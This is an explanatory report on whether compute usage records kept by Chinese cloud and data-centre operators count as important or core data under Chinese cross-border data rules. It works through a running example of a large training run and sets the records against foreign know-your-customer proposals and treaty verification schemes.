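# Whether compute usage records count as important data under Chinese cross-border data rules

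## What compute usage records are and who might ask for them

Compute usage records are the files that an operator of computing infrastructure keeps about its customers and their use of its machines, from contracts and bills to readings from individual chips. Developers of large AI models often rent computing power, so an outsider could learn from the operator's records who is training a large model, and on what scale, even if the developer does not disclose it. Since 2023, researchers and the US Department of Commerce have proposed schemes under which operators would give such records to governments, some of which would involve sending the records across borders.

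Chinese law restricts what data an operator in China may send abroad. It grades data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do, and data in the stricter grades needs state approval before it leaves the country. The grade of a compute usage record depends a good deal on the type of record, since the same company may store data as different as a customer's phone number and the total output of a data centre.

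### Five kinds of record

The relevant hardware is the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU built for the arithmetic that AI models need. A training run is the continuous computation in which developers make a model from data. They usually measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists in a table the data that cloud operators already hold, based on conversations with operators and the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon's cloud arm, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the six is Chinese, so the table is only indirect evidence of what a Chinese operator keeps. It is probably still a fair guide, because Alibaba has published research and data sets on the workloads in its own clusters, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has issued guidance telling operators to monitor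 compute use.

The customer identity file, record (a), is used to identify the renter. It holds names, billing addresses, card or bank details, tax identifiers, identity documents, and login times and internet addresses. It is the easiest record to falsify, since customers can fake much of the information in it. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that operators borrow a practice from banking and, for their largest customers, check the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the company on the contract.

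Record (b) is the bill in accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one chip rented for one hour). The operator knows which hardware the customer had and for how long, and the customer can hardly alter either figure. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed rate of use gives an estimate of the operations performed. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, base their whole reporting threshold on this conversion because operators already count accelerator-hours for billing. But the estimate covers everything the customer did, so twenty small experiments and one large training run can produce the same bill.

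Machine-level utilisation logs, record (c), help to tell those cases apart. Operators routinely measure power draw and the traffic between machines to keep a cluster healthy, and some also record how hard each accelerator's cores and memory are working. A large training run is recognisable in these logs because many thousands of chips run under a nearly constant load, exchange data in regular patterns and send little traffic to the outside internet. Researchers whom Heim and colleagues cite trained classifiers on logs from more than 3,000 accelerator jobs at MIT and reached 95 per cent accuracy in sorting AI workloads across ten model designs. Workloads in real data centres would be harder to classify than those in this field's experiments, which researchers mostly generated themselves on few types of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent is also high when each error may mean reporting an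 innocent customer to a regulator. The logs raise a confidentiality problem too, since a log from which a classifier can infer a model's design contains some of the customer's trade secrets.

Record (d), a training-run report, gives the total operations, start and end dates, hardware type and site. The table in *Governing Through the Cloud* does not include it. An operator would have to compile one from the bill, the logs and whatever the customer declares. It is perhaps a page long, and it is the most informative of the five records for anyone tracking AI development because it links a named customer to a model of a certain size at a particular place and time.

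Record (e) is a total across all customers, such as the accelerator-hours sold in a month at one campus or across a whole company. Heim and colleagues see a use for aggregated and anonymised figures of this sort in national policy, to track demand for computing power without revealing what individual customers do. How well a total hides individuals depends on the mix of customers. If one tenant occupies most of a campus, the campus total is close to that tenant's own usage. A total for a large operator's entire fleet also gives information about how much AI capacity a country has in service.

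None of the five contains the customer's code, training data or finished model. By design, operators ordinarily cannot inspect or keep these, and the record-keeping proposals discussed below do not depend on them doing so.

### A running example

Suppose that a Chinese cloud operator runs a campus of 12,000 racks, a rack being the cabinet that holds servers. One of its customers, a Chinese AI company, rents 20,000 accelerators there and trains a model with 10^26 operations. Each accelerator sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, averaged over the run. The arithmetic is then:

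- 20,000 × 4×10^14 = 8×10^18 operations a second for the whole cluster
- 10^26 ÷ 8×10^18 = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days
- 20,000 accelerators × 3,472 hours ≈ 69.4 million accelerator-hours on the bill

The operator, the customer and the speed per chip are all assumptions. The assumed speed is somewhat generous. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days, or a little over 2×10^14 operations a second per chip. At that speed, the 20,000 accelerators would need 270 days to perform the same number of operations.

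Someone who saw only the 69.4 million accelerator-hours on a bill, and assumed the slower chip, would estimate the run at about 5.4×10^25 operations. That is roughly half its true size and below a reporting threshold of 10^26, which the run exceeded.

| Record | What the operator would hold in the example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Customer identity file | The AI company's registration, owners, bank account, staff contacts and login addresses | Who is renting, and who stands behind them |
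| (b) Bill | About 69.4 million accelerator-hours over 145 days | A rough ceiling on the size of any model trained |
| (c) Utilisation logs | Load, power and network readings for 20,000 accelerators | That the work was one long training run, and something of its design |
| (d) Training-run report | 10^26 operations, two dates, the accelerator model, the campus | The scale, timing and place of a specific AI project |
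| (e) Totals | Accelerator-hours sold to all customers, at the campus or company-wide | How much capacity exists and how fully customers use it |

### Who would want the records abroad

The earliest detailed scheme arose from concern about China. Egan and Heim pointed out in October 2023 that American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators but not from renting them through the cloud. They proposed a know-your-customer rule modelled on banking. American operators would verify customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, keep records, and report to the US government any customers that matched a high-risk profile. Chinese companies would appear in the scheme as customers of American operators, and records held by operators inside China would stay there, at least at first.

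The records would not necessarily stay there permanently, because a purely national scheme can miss a training run that a developer splits between operators or countries. If the customer in the example did half its training in China and half in Malaysia, each operator would see 5×10^25 operations and neither would report anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, lists this fragmentation among the main weaknesses of customer checks. Operators could partly remedy this by counting chip-hours as they accumulate and raising a warning at set fractions of the threshold. But somebody still has to add the counts together, and when the operators are in different countries, that means either sending records across a border or trusting a foreign government's totals. Heim and colleagues concluded that their own oversight scheme depends on many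 countries adopting it, partly for this reason and partly because AI work would otherwise drift towards countries with lax rules.

The US government has come closest to turning such ideas into binding rules. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed duties for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", or rented computing power. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, details two of these duties.

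The first duty is to keep an identity file on every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. The file would contain name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number, and the IP address and time of each login, and the provider would keep it for at least two years after the account closed. Its contents are almost the same as those of record (a). The second duty is to report any transaction by a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have 15 days to give the Department the customer's particulars, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the model of accelerator, and the security arrangements for the finished AI model. This report matches record (d) except that it omits the site, because the form has a field for where the training request comes from but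 none for the data centre that carries it out.

A Chinese operator could come under these rules by reselling American capacity. The proposal would require American providers to make their foreign resellers check their own customers in the same way and report training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports to the Department. A reseller that persistently failed to comply would lose its supply. The proposal would not cover the operator in the running example, which sells time on its own machines on its own campus. It matters to that operator mainly because it contains the most exact list any government has published of the information it would like to have.

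The proposal has not become law, as far as public trackers show. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, and the last event on the timeline at Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, is the close of public comments on 29 April 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* overstates the effect of Executive Order 14110, the presidential order of October 2023 behind the training-run report, when it says the order imposed identity checks on providers and so set a working precedent. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, which led to this proposal. The order is no longer in force, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) refer to it as a former order in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

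A newer American rule addresses a related concern through export licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence for advanced accelerators if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule does not revive the customer files and training-run reports of 2024. It may still lead operators in, say, Singapore to ask much harder questions about who owns their Chinese customers, and those customers may have to answer with documents held in China.

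The remaining proposals are for treaties, which would directly involve the records of an operator in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would first locate the accelerators, through methods including mandatory reporting and power monitoring, and then check what they were being used for. Each side would want to verify the other's compliance, so American verifiers would need information from Chinese data centres. The training run in the example is 100 times the size of the largest run the agreement would allow, so a report on it would be evidence of a breach.

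*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification in two steps. The first is to set aside all the hardware that could not support a large training run, and the second is to verify that the rest is not being used for one. Records (b), (c) and (e) are the obvious evidence for both steps. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a global registry of computing hardware, checks on customers who buy computing power, and audits of compute logs. All of these measures are still only proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

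The possible recipients are a foreign commerce ministry, a foreign company acting under that ministry's rules, and an international body that might include China. Chinese law treats a request from a foreign authority separately from the grading of the data.

### The Chinese rules and regulators

Chinese data law consists of several layers, and a lower layer may not contradict a higher one. Ashurst's *China Releases New Regulations on Network Data Security Management*, a briefing by an international law firm, gives the order of the upper layers: three laws at the top, then a regulation of the State Council (China's cabinet), then the rules of individual regulators. Technical standards come below these. From the top down, the ones that bear on an operator's records are:

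- the Cybersecurity Law, on the security of networks, with heavier duties for critical information infrastructure, the systems that the authorities have designated as vital;
- the Data Security Law, which is equal in rank and provides for the grading of data;
- the Personal Information Protection Law, also equal in rank, on information about identifiable people;
- the Network Data Security Management Regulations of the State Council, in force since 1 January 2025, which fill in details that the three laws left open;
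- the measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that examines transfers of data abroad in what is known as the outbound security assessment;
- the measures of MIIT, which regulates telecoms, cloud and data-centre operators as well as industrial firms;
- recommended standards, chiefly GB/T 43697-2024 on classifying data in general and YD/T 3867-2024 on identifying important data in the telecom sector, which includes data centres.

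The laws on this list are broad, and the details that might settle the status of a particular file tend to be in ministry measures and standards. An operator with a practical question therefore usually has to read the list from the bottom up.

The grading has three levels. Core data, the strictest level, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and similar state interests. Important data, the next level, is data whose leak or misuse could endanger security, the economy, social stability or public health. Everything else is general data. Personal information is classified separately and can fall within any of the three levels, so the staff contacts in a customer identity file are personal information whatever the file's level. The data handler, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, carries the duties that go with each level. Letting a person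 abroad view or retrieve data stored in China counts as an outbound transfer, so those duties can arise even if nobody sends a file overseas.

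## The general test for important data and core data

### Definitions in the law and regulations

Important data is the older category. The Cybersecurity Law already regulated its export when the Data Security Law of 2021 added core data. Article 21 of the 2021 law counts data as core if it is "related to national security", to the economy's lifelines, to key matters of livelihood or to major public interests, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The article does not define important data, but under it government departments and regions draw up catalogues of such data. They grade data by its importance to economic and social development, and by the damage that altering, destroying, leaking or misusing it would cause.

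A literal reading of "related to national security" would turn almost all data that is important for security reasons into core data and leave little in the lower category. A later national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, avoids this by separating the two grades according to how severe the harm would be.

The CAC defined important data in Article 19 of its 2022 measures on the outbound security assessment. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the article covers any data that "may harm" national security, economic operations, social stability, or public health or security if someone alters, destroys, leaks or misuses it. The list of harms ends in "etc.", and the definition has no limit by sector, size or precision. Many business records could meet it, because a lawyer can usually describe some chain of events that ends in harm to the economy.

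The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations of 2024 define important data more narrowly than the CAC's measures do. Sabio's (2024) *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* translates Article 62 as covering data "in a specific field, group or region or with a certain precision and scale". Misuse of the data must also be able to "directly" endanger the same interests, and the list of harms no longer ends in "etc.". The word "directly" probably excludes more than the limit to a specific field, which excludes little because every record belongs to some field. Since the Regulations outrank the CAC's measures, an operator has good reason to rely on the narrower wording. The Regulations do not define core data, and Article 63 leaves its handling to separate state rules.

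Earlier drafts were much broader. Ashurst describes a 2017 draft standard that listed important data by industry and included financial transaction information and even some court judgments. It would also have required a security review for any transfer above 1,000 gigabytes. If each of the 20,000 accelerators in the running example produced 80 bytes of readings a second, the machine-level utilisation logs, record (c), would grow by about 138 gigabytes a day and pass that limit in just over a week, whether or not they contained anything sensitive. The 2017 rules never got beyond the draft stage. The draft of the 2024 Regulations also contained examples of important data, but the State Council deleted them from the final text, according to Morgan Lewis' *China publishes finalized regulation for administration of network data security* (2024).

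### The national standard and its grading table

An operator looking for examples of important data has to turn to GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, describes the standard's history in its translation and commentary, *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024). Chinese officials began work on a separate standard for identifying important data in April 2021 and published three drafts in the first half of 2022. They never approved it, and guidelines for identifying important data instead became Annex G of GB/T 43697-2024.

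The standard defines important data in nearly the same words as the Regulations. Code of China's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024), which translates the term as "key data", adds in a note to the definition that data affecting only the organisation or individual citizens is generally not important data. Core data is important data that has high coverage or precision, large scale and a certain depth, and whose illegal use or sharing may directly affect political security. A second note adds the wider interests from the Data Security Law, such as the lifelines of the economy.

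The procedure for grading has four steps, which Huld, in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*, sets out in some detail. The data handler begins by deciding what to grade: a single field, a table or file, or derived data such as a statistic. For a cloud operator the candidates include one customer's bill, the whole billing database and the monthly total calculated from it, and these may well end up with different grades. Next, the handler notes the features that affect sensitivity, including sector, region, precision, scale and coverage. For derived data it also considers depth, meaning how much hidden information the processing has brought out. It then works out whose interests a leak or misuse would harm, and how badly. Finally, it reads the grade off a table:

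| Whose interests suffer | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Operation of the economy | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

Under the table, ordinary harm to national security is enough to make data important, but harm to the economy, social order or the public interest has to be serious. Harm to a company or a private person never raises data above the general grade, however severe it is. If a leak would damage several interests, the handler applies the highest resulting grade. A sector's regulator can also designate data as important after its own assessment.

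Severity depends on whose interests are at stake. Huld explains that for the top four rows of the table, it is measured against the interests of the country, society or sector as a whole. A leak that bankrupted the AI company in the running example might do only modest harm to the economy. According to a note to the table, however, harm to a large number of people or organisations may also amount to harm to national security, the economy, social order or the public interest.

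Data that narrowly misses the important grade still gets some protection. Alibaba Cloud's *Mapping between data classification and categorization templates and new national standards*, a guide to the company's data-labelling product, shows that Annex H of the standard divides general data into four levels. The top level includes data that could do ordinary harm to the economy, social order or the public interest. The product labels this level "core confidential data", which a customer could easily confuse with the legal category of core data.

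Industry practice can be stricter than the standard. CSA大中华区's *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (2024) is a practical guide from the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with contributions from China Telecom and other companies. Its sample five-level scheme puts important data at level 4 and core data at level 5. It also assigns level 4 to data whose leak would do particularly serious damage to the organisation alone, and level 5 to data whose leak would do ordinary harm to national security. Each is one grade higher than in the national standard. An operator that followed the guide could therefore label commercially sensitive bills as important data when the standard would treat them as general data.

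The classification of compute records depends heavily on which row applies. If a leaked record weakens China's position in AI and this counts as harm to the economy, the harm must be serious for the record to be important data, whereas ordinary harm is enough if it counts as harm to national security. Annex E of the standard supports treating it as harm to national security. Its list of national-security considerations includes scientific and technological strength, key core technologies, international competitiveness in science and technology and, separately, the security of AI. The annex is only informative and lists matters to consider, so a mention there does not prove that any harm would occur. Still, an official who wanted to classify a compute record as important data would probably start with the annex.

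### Compute records and the factors in Annex G

Annex G contains 18 factors, ranging from undisclosed territorial data to the design of nuclear power stations. Its opening sentence requires data to satisfy the grading rule before the factors apply, but its last sentence allows data that matches any one factor to be identified as important. The two sentences are consistent if a record that matches a factor is only a candidate and must still pass the harm test. A cautious operator might nevertheless rely on the last sentence alone and treat every match as important data.

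Five of the factors could plausibly apply to records of computing use:

| Factor | Examples in Annex G | Records it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific strength, international competitiveness or export-controlled items | Major national research achievements; designs, source code and key parameters of controlled items | (d) training-run report; (c) logs, if they show a model's design |
| Operation and security of critical information infrastructure | System configuration, network topology, maintenance records, audit logs | (c) logs; login records in (a) and hardware details in (d) |
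| Information useful for cyberattacks on key targets | Lists of government and military-industrial customers; undisclosed purchases | (a) identity file; (b) bill and (d) report for such a customer |
| State of the economy or a key sector; industrial competitiveness | Unpublished statistics; trade secrets of key enterprises | (e) totals; (b), (c) and (d) for a key enterprise |
| Security in other fields, including AI | None | Possibly (c), (d) and (e) |

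The competitiveness factor fits the training-run report best. In the running example, a foreign reader would learn from the report that a named Chinese company had sustained a 145-day run of 10^26 operations on a particular model of accelerator. If the chips were Chinese, the report would also show how well domestic hardware performs at that scale. But most of the examples in Annex G concern technical knowledge that would help somebody copy a product, and the report contains no method, code or design. Detailed logs are closer to those examples because a trained classifier may be able to infer a model's design from them. The identity file has little to do with scientific strength. The bill gives only a rough upper limit on a model's size, and a company-wide total is relevant mainly because computing capacity affects how much AI research a country can do.

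Both the Regulations and the standard require that the data "directly" endanger China. This more plausibly excludes harm that reaches the country only through one company's losses than harm that depends on a foreign government's response. The first reading would agree with the note about data affecting only the organisation itself. An operator might object that a foreign government that learned of the run would still have to act, for instance by tightening its chip controls, before China suffered any harm. But that argument would probably also exclude data on the production capacity and reserves of strategic materials, which Annex G gives as an example and which is equally harmless until a foreign state uses it.

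The infrastructure factor depends on whether the authorities have designated the system as critical information infrastructure, which the record does not show. If they have designated the campus, the logs match Annex G almost word for word, as it names maintenance records and audit logs. The same may hold if the campus is not designated but the customer runs a designated system on it. Login times and internet addresses in the identity file could also help an attacker, and the accelerator model in a training-run report is information about core hardware. A bill that states only hours and prices is much less useful for an attack, as is a monthly total, although the total reflects how busy the infrastructure is.

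An operator could reduce the risk by editing the logs. Hourly averages of power draw, without machine names or network addresses, would still show a long and steady training run but give an attacker little help. CSA大中华区 advises companies to lower the grade of data, where justified, after removing or masking sensitive details. Editing would do less to address a concern about competitiveness, because the logs would still show the scale and timing of the run.

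Annex G gives lists of government and military-industrial customers as an example of important data because an attacker could use them to choose targets, or to reach one through its suppliers. An operator's complete customer register might count as such a list if it includes even a few defence manufacturers, but the identity file of one ordinary AI company does not. A single bill for one of those manufacturers could also qualify, as a record of an undisclosed purchase, so two bills in the same format may deserve different grades. Totals without customer names avoid the problem unless a sensitive customer occupies most of the campus.

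Some evidence suggests that local authorities think along similar lines. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) is a negative list, meaning a free-trade zone's list of data that still needs an export procedure. Its section on cars treats information as important data if it is unsuitable for disclosure and arises from providing connected-vehicle services to government bodies, defence firms and other sensitive institutions. Cloud computing is a different service, but the reason for protecting the customer is much the same. Article 16 of the 2024 Regulations also bars companies that serve state agencies or operators of critical information infrastructure from passing on these customers' data without their consent, whatever the data's grade.

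The reference to AI security is the hardest to interpret. Linklaters' *China*, a law-firm briefing on the standard, reports that the item was missing from a version leaked in 2023 and links its addition to China's first regulation on generative AI. It could refer to protecting AI systems against attack and tampering, in which case the logs are the only obvious candidate, and only if they contain details an attacker could use. It could also refer to AI as a strategic field, since the same sentence lists space, the deep sea and nuclear matters. Training-run reports and national totals would then be relevant too. Annex E slightly favours the narrower interpretation because it mentions AI alongside cyberspace, critical infrastructure and the risk of cyberattacks.

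### The argument that one customer's bill is general data

A leaked bill mainly harms the customer. Competitors of the AI company in the running example would learn that it had used about 69.4 million accelerator-hours, and perhaps what it paid for them. The company might lose an advantage in negotiations or have to reveal its plans early. In the grading table, these are harms to an organisation's rights, which leave the data in the general grade even when particularly serious. The note to the definition leads to the same result.

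The bill also reveals little about the technology, since it is a poor guide to the size of any training run and contains nothing about the design of the model or the network. The official approach to ordinary commercial records has also become more lenient since 2017. Ashurst cites a statement by the Shanghai government that financial institutions in the city's free-trade zone may freely send abroad data used in their ordinary business. The statement concerned finance and does not bind MIIT, but invoices are among the most ordinary kinds of business data.

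This argument seems close to conclusive for a customer that rents a few hundred accelerators, but it is weaker for the customer in the example. A bill of that size probably identifies a leading AI developer, and Annex G includes the trade secrets of "key enterprises" without defining the term. If the authorities regarded the customer as a key enterprise, they could say that the leak affected more than the organisation itself. They would still need to find serious harm to the economy or at least ordinary harm to national security. One company's spending on computing seems unlikely to meet either test, so even this large bill should probably remain general data unless the customer is sensitive.

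### The argument that totals are important data

Under the standard, records that are harmless individually may still pose a security risk when combined. One principle that Huld lists is a requirement to consider the security impact of combining data from several fields, groups or regions, as well as that of each item alone. CSA大中华区 advises companies to grade data again after pooling it from different sources, and to set the new grade no lower than the original. It also recommends a review when the volume of data changes markedly, for example by more than 20 per cent.

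The operator can pool its bills in two ways. It may put them all in one database, which then shows the needs of every customer, including any sensitive ones. Or it may add them up and keep only a total, such as the accelerator-hours sold in a month. The total contains no names, but it may contain information that no single bill does. A total for a large operator's whole fleet, broken down by campus and type of chip, would show how much AI capacity is in service, where it is, and how much is idle.

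The best case for grading such a total as important starts with Annex G's example of unpublished statistics about a key sector. It also relies on Annex E to treat damage to China's technological competitiveness as harm to national security, for which ordinary harm is enough. A foreign government could use the total to judge whether its chip controls were working and where to tighten them. If computing power is a strategic resource, the example of strategic materials also supports the case, because figures for available accelerators resemble figures for production capacity and reserves.

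The car section of the Beijing negative list classifies data as important if it reflects the operation of a charging network in a given area. The listed details include the location and usage of charging points, billing and payment information, and statistics for vehicles and sites. A data centre's occupancy and billing figures are similar. If the authorities think data on the use of car chargers in a region is important, they could easily think the same of data on the use of its accelerators. But this section covers only cars in one free-trade zone, and an outsider might also use charging data to study traffic or the power grid, so it would be unwise to treat it as a general rule about infrastructure statistics.

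Totals do not always hide individual customers, either. Suppose the campus in the example sold 1.6 million accelerator-hours in the month before the training run and 16 million in its first full month. The increase of 14.4 million equals 20,000 accelerators running continuously for 30 days. Someone with the monthly totals could infer when the run began and how much hardware it used. With other information about the campus, they might also guess who the customer was.

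On the other hand, a total from a campus with hundreds of small tenants reveals very little about any of them, and one campus may represent a tiny share of national capacity. Anonymisation is also a recognised reason for lowering a grade. The statistics in Annex G are unpublished, so an operator that already reports its capacity to investors would have a good argument that the figures it has disclosed are not covered. The general test refers to scale, precision and coverage but does not specify how many accelerators or customers a total must include before it becomes important data.

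The argument is therefore strongest for recent, unpublished, company-wide figures from a major operator, and fairly weak for a single month's total from a campus with many tenants. It also complicates schemes that collect reports from many operators, because each operator might send abroad only a modest amount of general data while the recipient gradually assembles something close to a national picture. The grading procedure concerns what the individual data handler holds, but a regulator aware of the whole scheme would probably look at the combined result, and the principle on pooled data offers some support for doing so.

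### What would make a record core data

The thresholds for core data are high. Under the grading table, a record must be able to cause serious harm to national security or particularly serious harm to the economy, social order or the public interest. In CISTEC's translation of the grading rule, important data also counts as core if it directly affects political security and is unusually broad in coverage, or unusually precise, large, deep or significant. Data also qualifies if the relevant state departments assess it as core.

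None of the five records seems likely to count as core data in the ordinary business of one operator. A report on a single commercial training run might embarrass the company or inform a rival government, but that falls well short of threatening political security. Linklaters notes that the final Annex G omitted several items from the leaked version, including data affecting state sovereignty and the political system and undisclosed intelligence and law-enforcement data. The firm tentatively guesses that these items had moved up to core data or into other protected categories such as state secrets. If that is right, core data mainly covers matters far removed from cloud billing.

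The classification of usage logs could depend on the customer. If the logs came from a cluster running a designated system for the power grid or the payments network, and contained enough detail for an attacker to disable that system, they might meet the threshold for core data, which is serious harm to national security. The standard does not apply to military data or state secrets, so an operator could not rely on its grading table to conclude that records of a military customer's computing use were only general or important data.

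Broad coverage is also one of the features that can turn important data into core data. One operator's totals describe only that operator, but a data set of every large accelerator cluster in China, with locations, chip types, tenants and utilisation, would show a foreign state most of the country's AI capacity. An official could argue that its misuse would seriously harm national security. No single company would normally hold this data, but a ministry might, and so might an international registry of computing hardware that some treaty proposals envisage. The proposals need broad coverage to prevent countries from hiding training runs, but that coverage could also lead China to classify the registry's data as core data.

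Article 45 of the Data Security Law sets a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan for violating the rules on core data in a way that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests. The authorities may also suspend the business or revoke its licences, and bring criminal charges if the conduct is a crime.

### The legal force of a recommended standard

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which CISTEC compares to a guideline. Under Article 9 of the 2024 Regulations, data handlers must follow the mandatory requirements of national standards, but a recommended standard does not automatically fall under that duty. The standard labels Annex G "normative", which only means that a company claiming to follow the standard must follow the annex too. An operator would not break the law simply by using a different method to grade its bills.

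Ignoring the standard would still be imprudent. Article 29 of the Regulations requires data handlers to identify important data and report it to the authorities under the relevant state rules, and GB/T 43697-2024 is the most detailed general method available for identifying it. An operator that had graded its records under the standard and kept its reasoning would be better able to defend itself than one that had relied on its own judgement. This matters even though data needs no outbound assessment as important data until the authorities have notified the handler that it is important or published it as such.

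The standard also gains influence through the bodies that use it. Its stated purposes include helping regulators write rules for their own sectors. One result is *农业农村数据分类分级指南*, a draft guide for agricultural and rural data, which lists the standard among the documents needed to apply the guide. *国标《数据安全技术 数据分类分级规则》分析与解读* (Shan and Zuo, 2024) calls the standard a foundation for China's systems of data-export management, security review and data trading. Shan and Zuo have a reason to favour it, since they work at the University of Science and Technology of China, which helped draft it. However, the spread of sector rules based on the standard supports their point.

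Huld explains that companies should apply a regulator's sector rules in detail where they exist, and use the national standard for method. If their sector has no recognised rules, or the rules do not cover a type of data, companies grade the data directly under the standard. For data centres, MIIT's telecom guideline, YD/T 3867-2024, contains more specific thresholds. An operator would therefore check the guideline before relying on the general test alone to decide whether its logs or totals are important data.

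## Operating records of large data centres and cloud platforms

MIIT's telecom guideline, YD/T 3867-2024, comes closer than any other published Chinese text to describing compute usage records. The 2021 version covered only the basic telecom companies, which run the country's main networks, while the current version also covers data centres. *YD/T 3867-2024 English PDF*, a catalogue entry from a seller of Chinese standards, lists its issue date as 5 July 2024 and its effective date as 1 October 2024.

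Its detailed rules appear in an approval draft, *电信领域重要数据识别指南（报批稿）*, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues wrote at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. The final version may differ on some points, but large changes are unlikely because *21项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025), a list of new telecom standards, describes the final version's scope in the same words as the draft.

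Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on MIIT's guidelines for identifying important data* (2024) records that MIIT opened a week of public comment on a proposed amendment to the guideline on 10 October 2024, nine days after the guideline took effect. MIIT consulted again on a revised amendment in November. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on revised MIIT's guidelines for identifying important data* (2024) ends with that consultation and lists no outcome.

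### Which operators the guideline covers

The draft applies to companies that hold a telecom business licence and decide for themselves why and how to process data. It lists internet data centres among these companies, along with basic telecom companies and providers of internet access, online transaction processing and internet information services. Zhong Lun's *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2023) explains that China licenses data centres as a telecom business. Any data a licence holder produces or collects in that business is telecom data, including all five kinds of compute usage record.

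Cloud services belong to the same licence class. MIIT's guidance on protecting data-centre customers, *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*, divides the class mainly into traditional data centres and "internet resource collaboration", the licensing term for cloud services. It lists three kinds of business, which are hosting servers, storing data, and computing. Computing includes model training and compute scheduling (assigning customers' jobs to available machines). The guidance therefore clearly covers a company that rents out accelerators for AI training.

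An AI company that trains models on its own machines and sells no computing power may hold a telecom licence for another service, such as a public chatbot, but its training logs do not obviously come from that service. A compliance guide that 17 Chinese industry bodies released for comment, *工业和信息化领域数据安全合规指引（征求意见稿）* (2024), refers software and IT companies to a separate guideline for industrial data. Which guideline covers a training log could therefore depend on whether the developer rents or owns its accelerators.

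Foreign-owned operators have to consider the guideline too. In October 2024, MIIT launched a pilot that lets foreign companies run wholly owned data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2024). Such a company's head office would normally expect regular usage figures from its Chinese subsidiary. Even showing those figures to staff abroad on a shared dashboard would be an outbound transfer.

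The guideline does not apply to data processing that involves military matters, government affairs or state secrets, which other state rules govern, so an operator cannot use it to establish that the logs of a cluster it runs for a ministry are not important data.

### Which facilities count as key

Most of the rules relevant to a data centre concern "key network facilities and information systems". Zhang and colleagues define these as facilities and systems whose destruction, failure or data leaks could endanger national security, the economy and people's livelihood, or the public interest. Three of the seven entries in their list cover backbone networks, satellite networks and the upper levels of the domain-name system. A data centre or cloud platform could qualify under any of the other four:

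- it stores at least 500 petabytes of data or has at least 10,000 server racks;
- it has a grade of three or above on the security scale for communications networks, and its operator was worth at least 10 billion yuan at the end of the previous year or had at least 100 million active users during it;
- the authorities have designated it as critical information infrastructure in the telecom sector;
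- the regulator has identified it as key for some other reason.

The campus in the running example has 12,000 racks and qualifies on that basis alone. It would still qualify if every rack held ordinary web servers, because the threshold doesn't depend on computing power. *名词解释*, a glossary from the Beijing government, uses a more suitable measure, operations per second, and gives figures for large installations in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). The AI company's cluster sustains 8 exaflops.

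### A stand-alone AI centre

Racks are a poor measure for AI because accelerators pack a great deal of computing into a small space. Suppose that each rack holds four servers with eight accelerators apiece:

- 20,000 accelerators ÷ 32 per rack = 625 racks
- 625 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 5 per cent of the racks on the campus
- 10,000 racks × 32 per rack = 320,000 accelerators needed to reach the threshold

If the operator moved the cluster to a building of its own, the new centre would have only one sixteenth of the racks needed to count as key, but it could still carry out the whole training run. Even at eight accelerators to a rack, the cluster would fill only 2,500 racks, still well below the threshold. A centre just below the threshold, with almost 320,000 accelerators of the same speed, could finish the run of 10^26 operations in about nine days.

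The 500-petabyte storage threshold is not much more likely to apply. If a full snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up 14 terabytes, the centre would have to keep more than 35,000 snapshots to reach the threshold. A developer that trains on video might come closer, since raw video takes up far more space than text. It is unclear whether a data centre's "maximum" storage volume in the draft means its installed capacity or the most data it has ever held.

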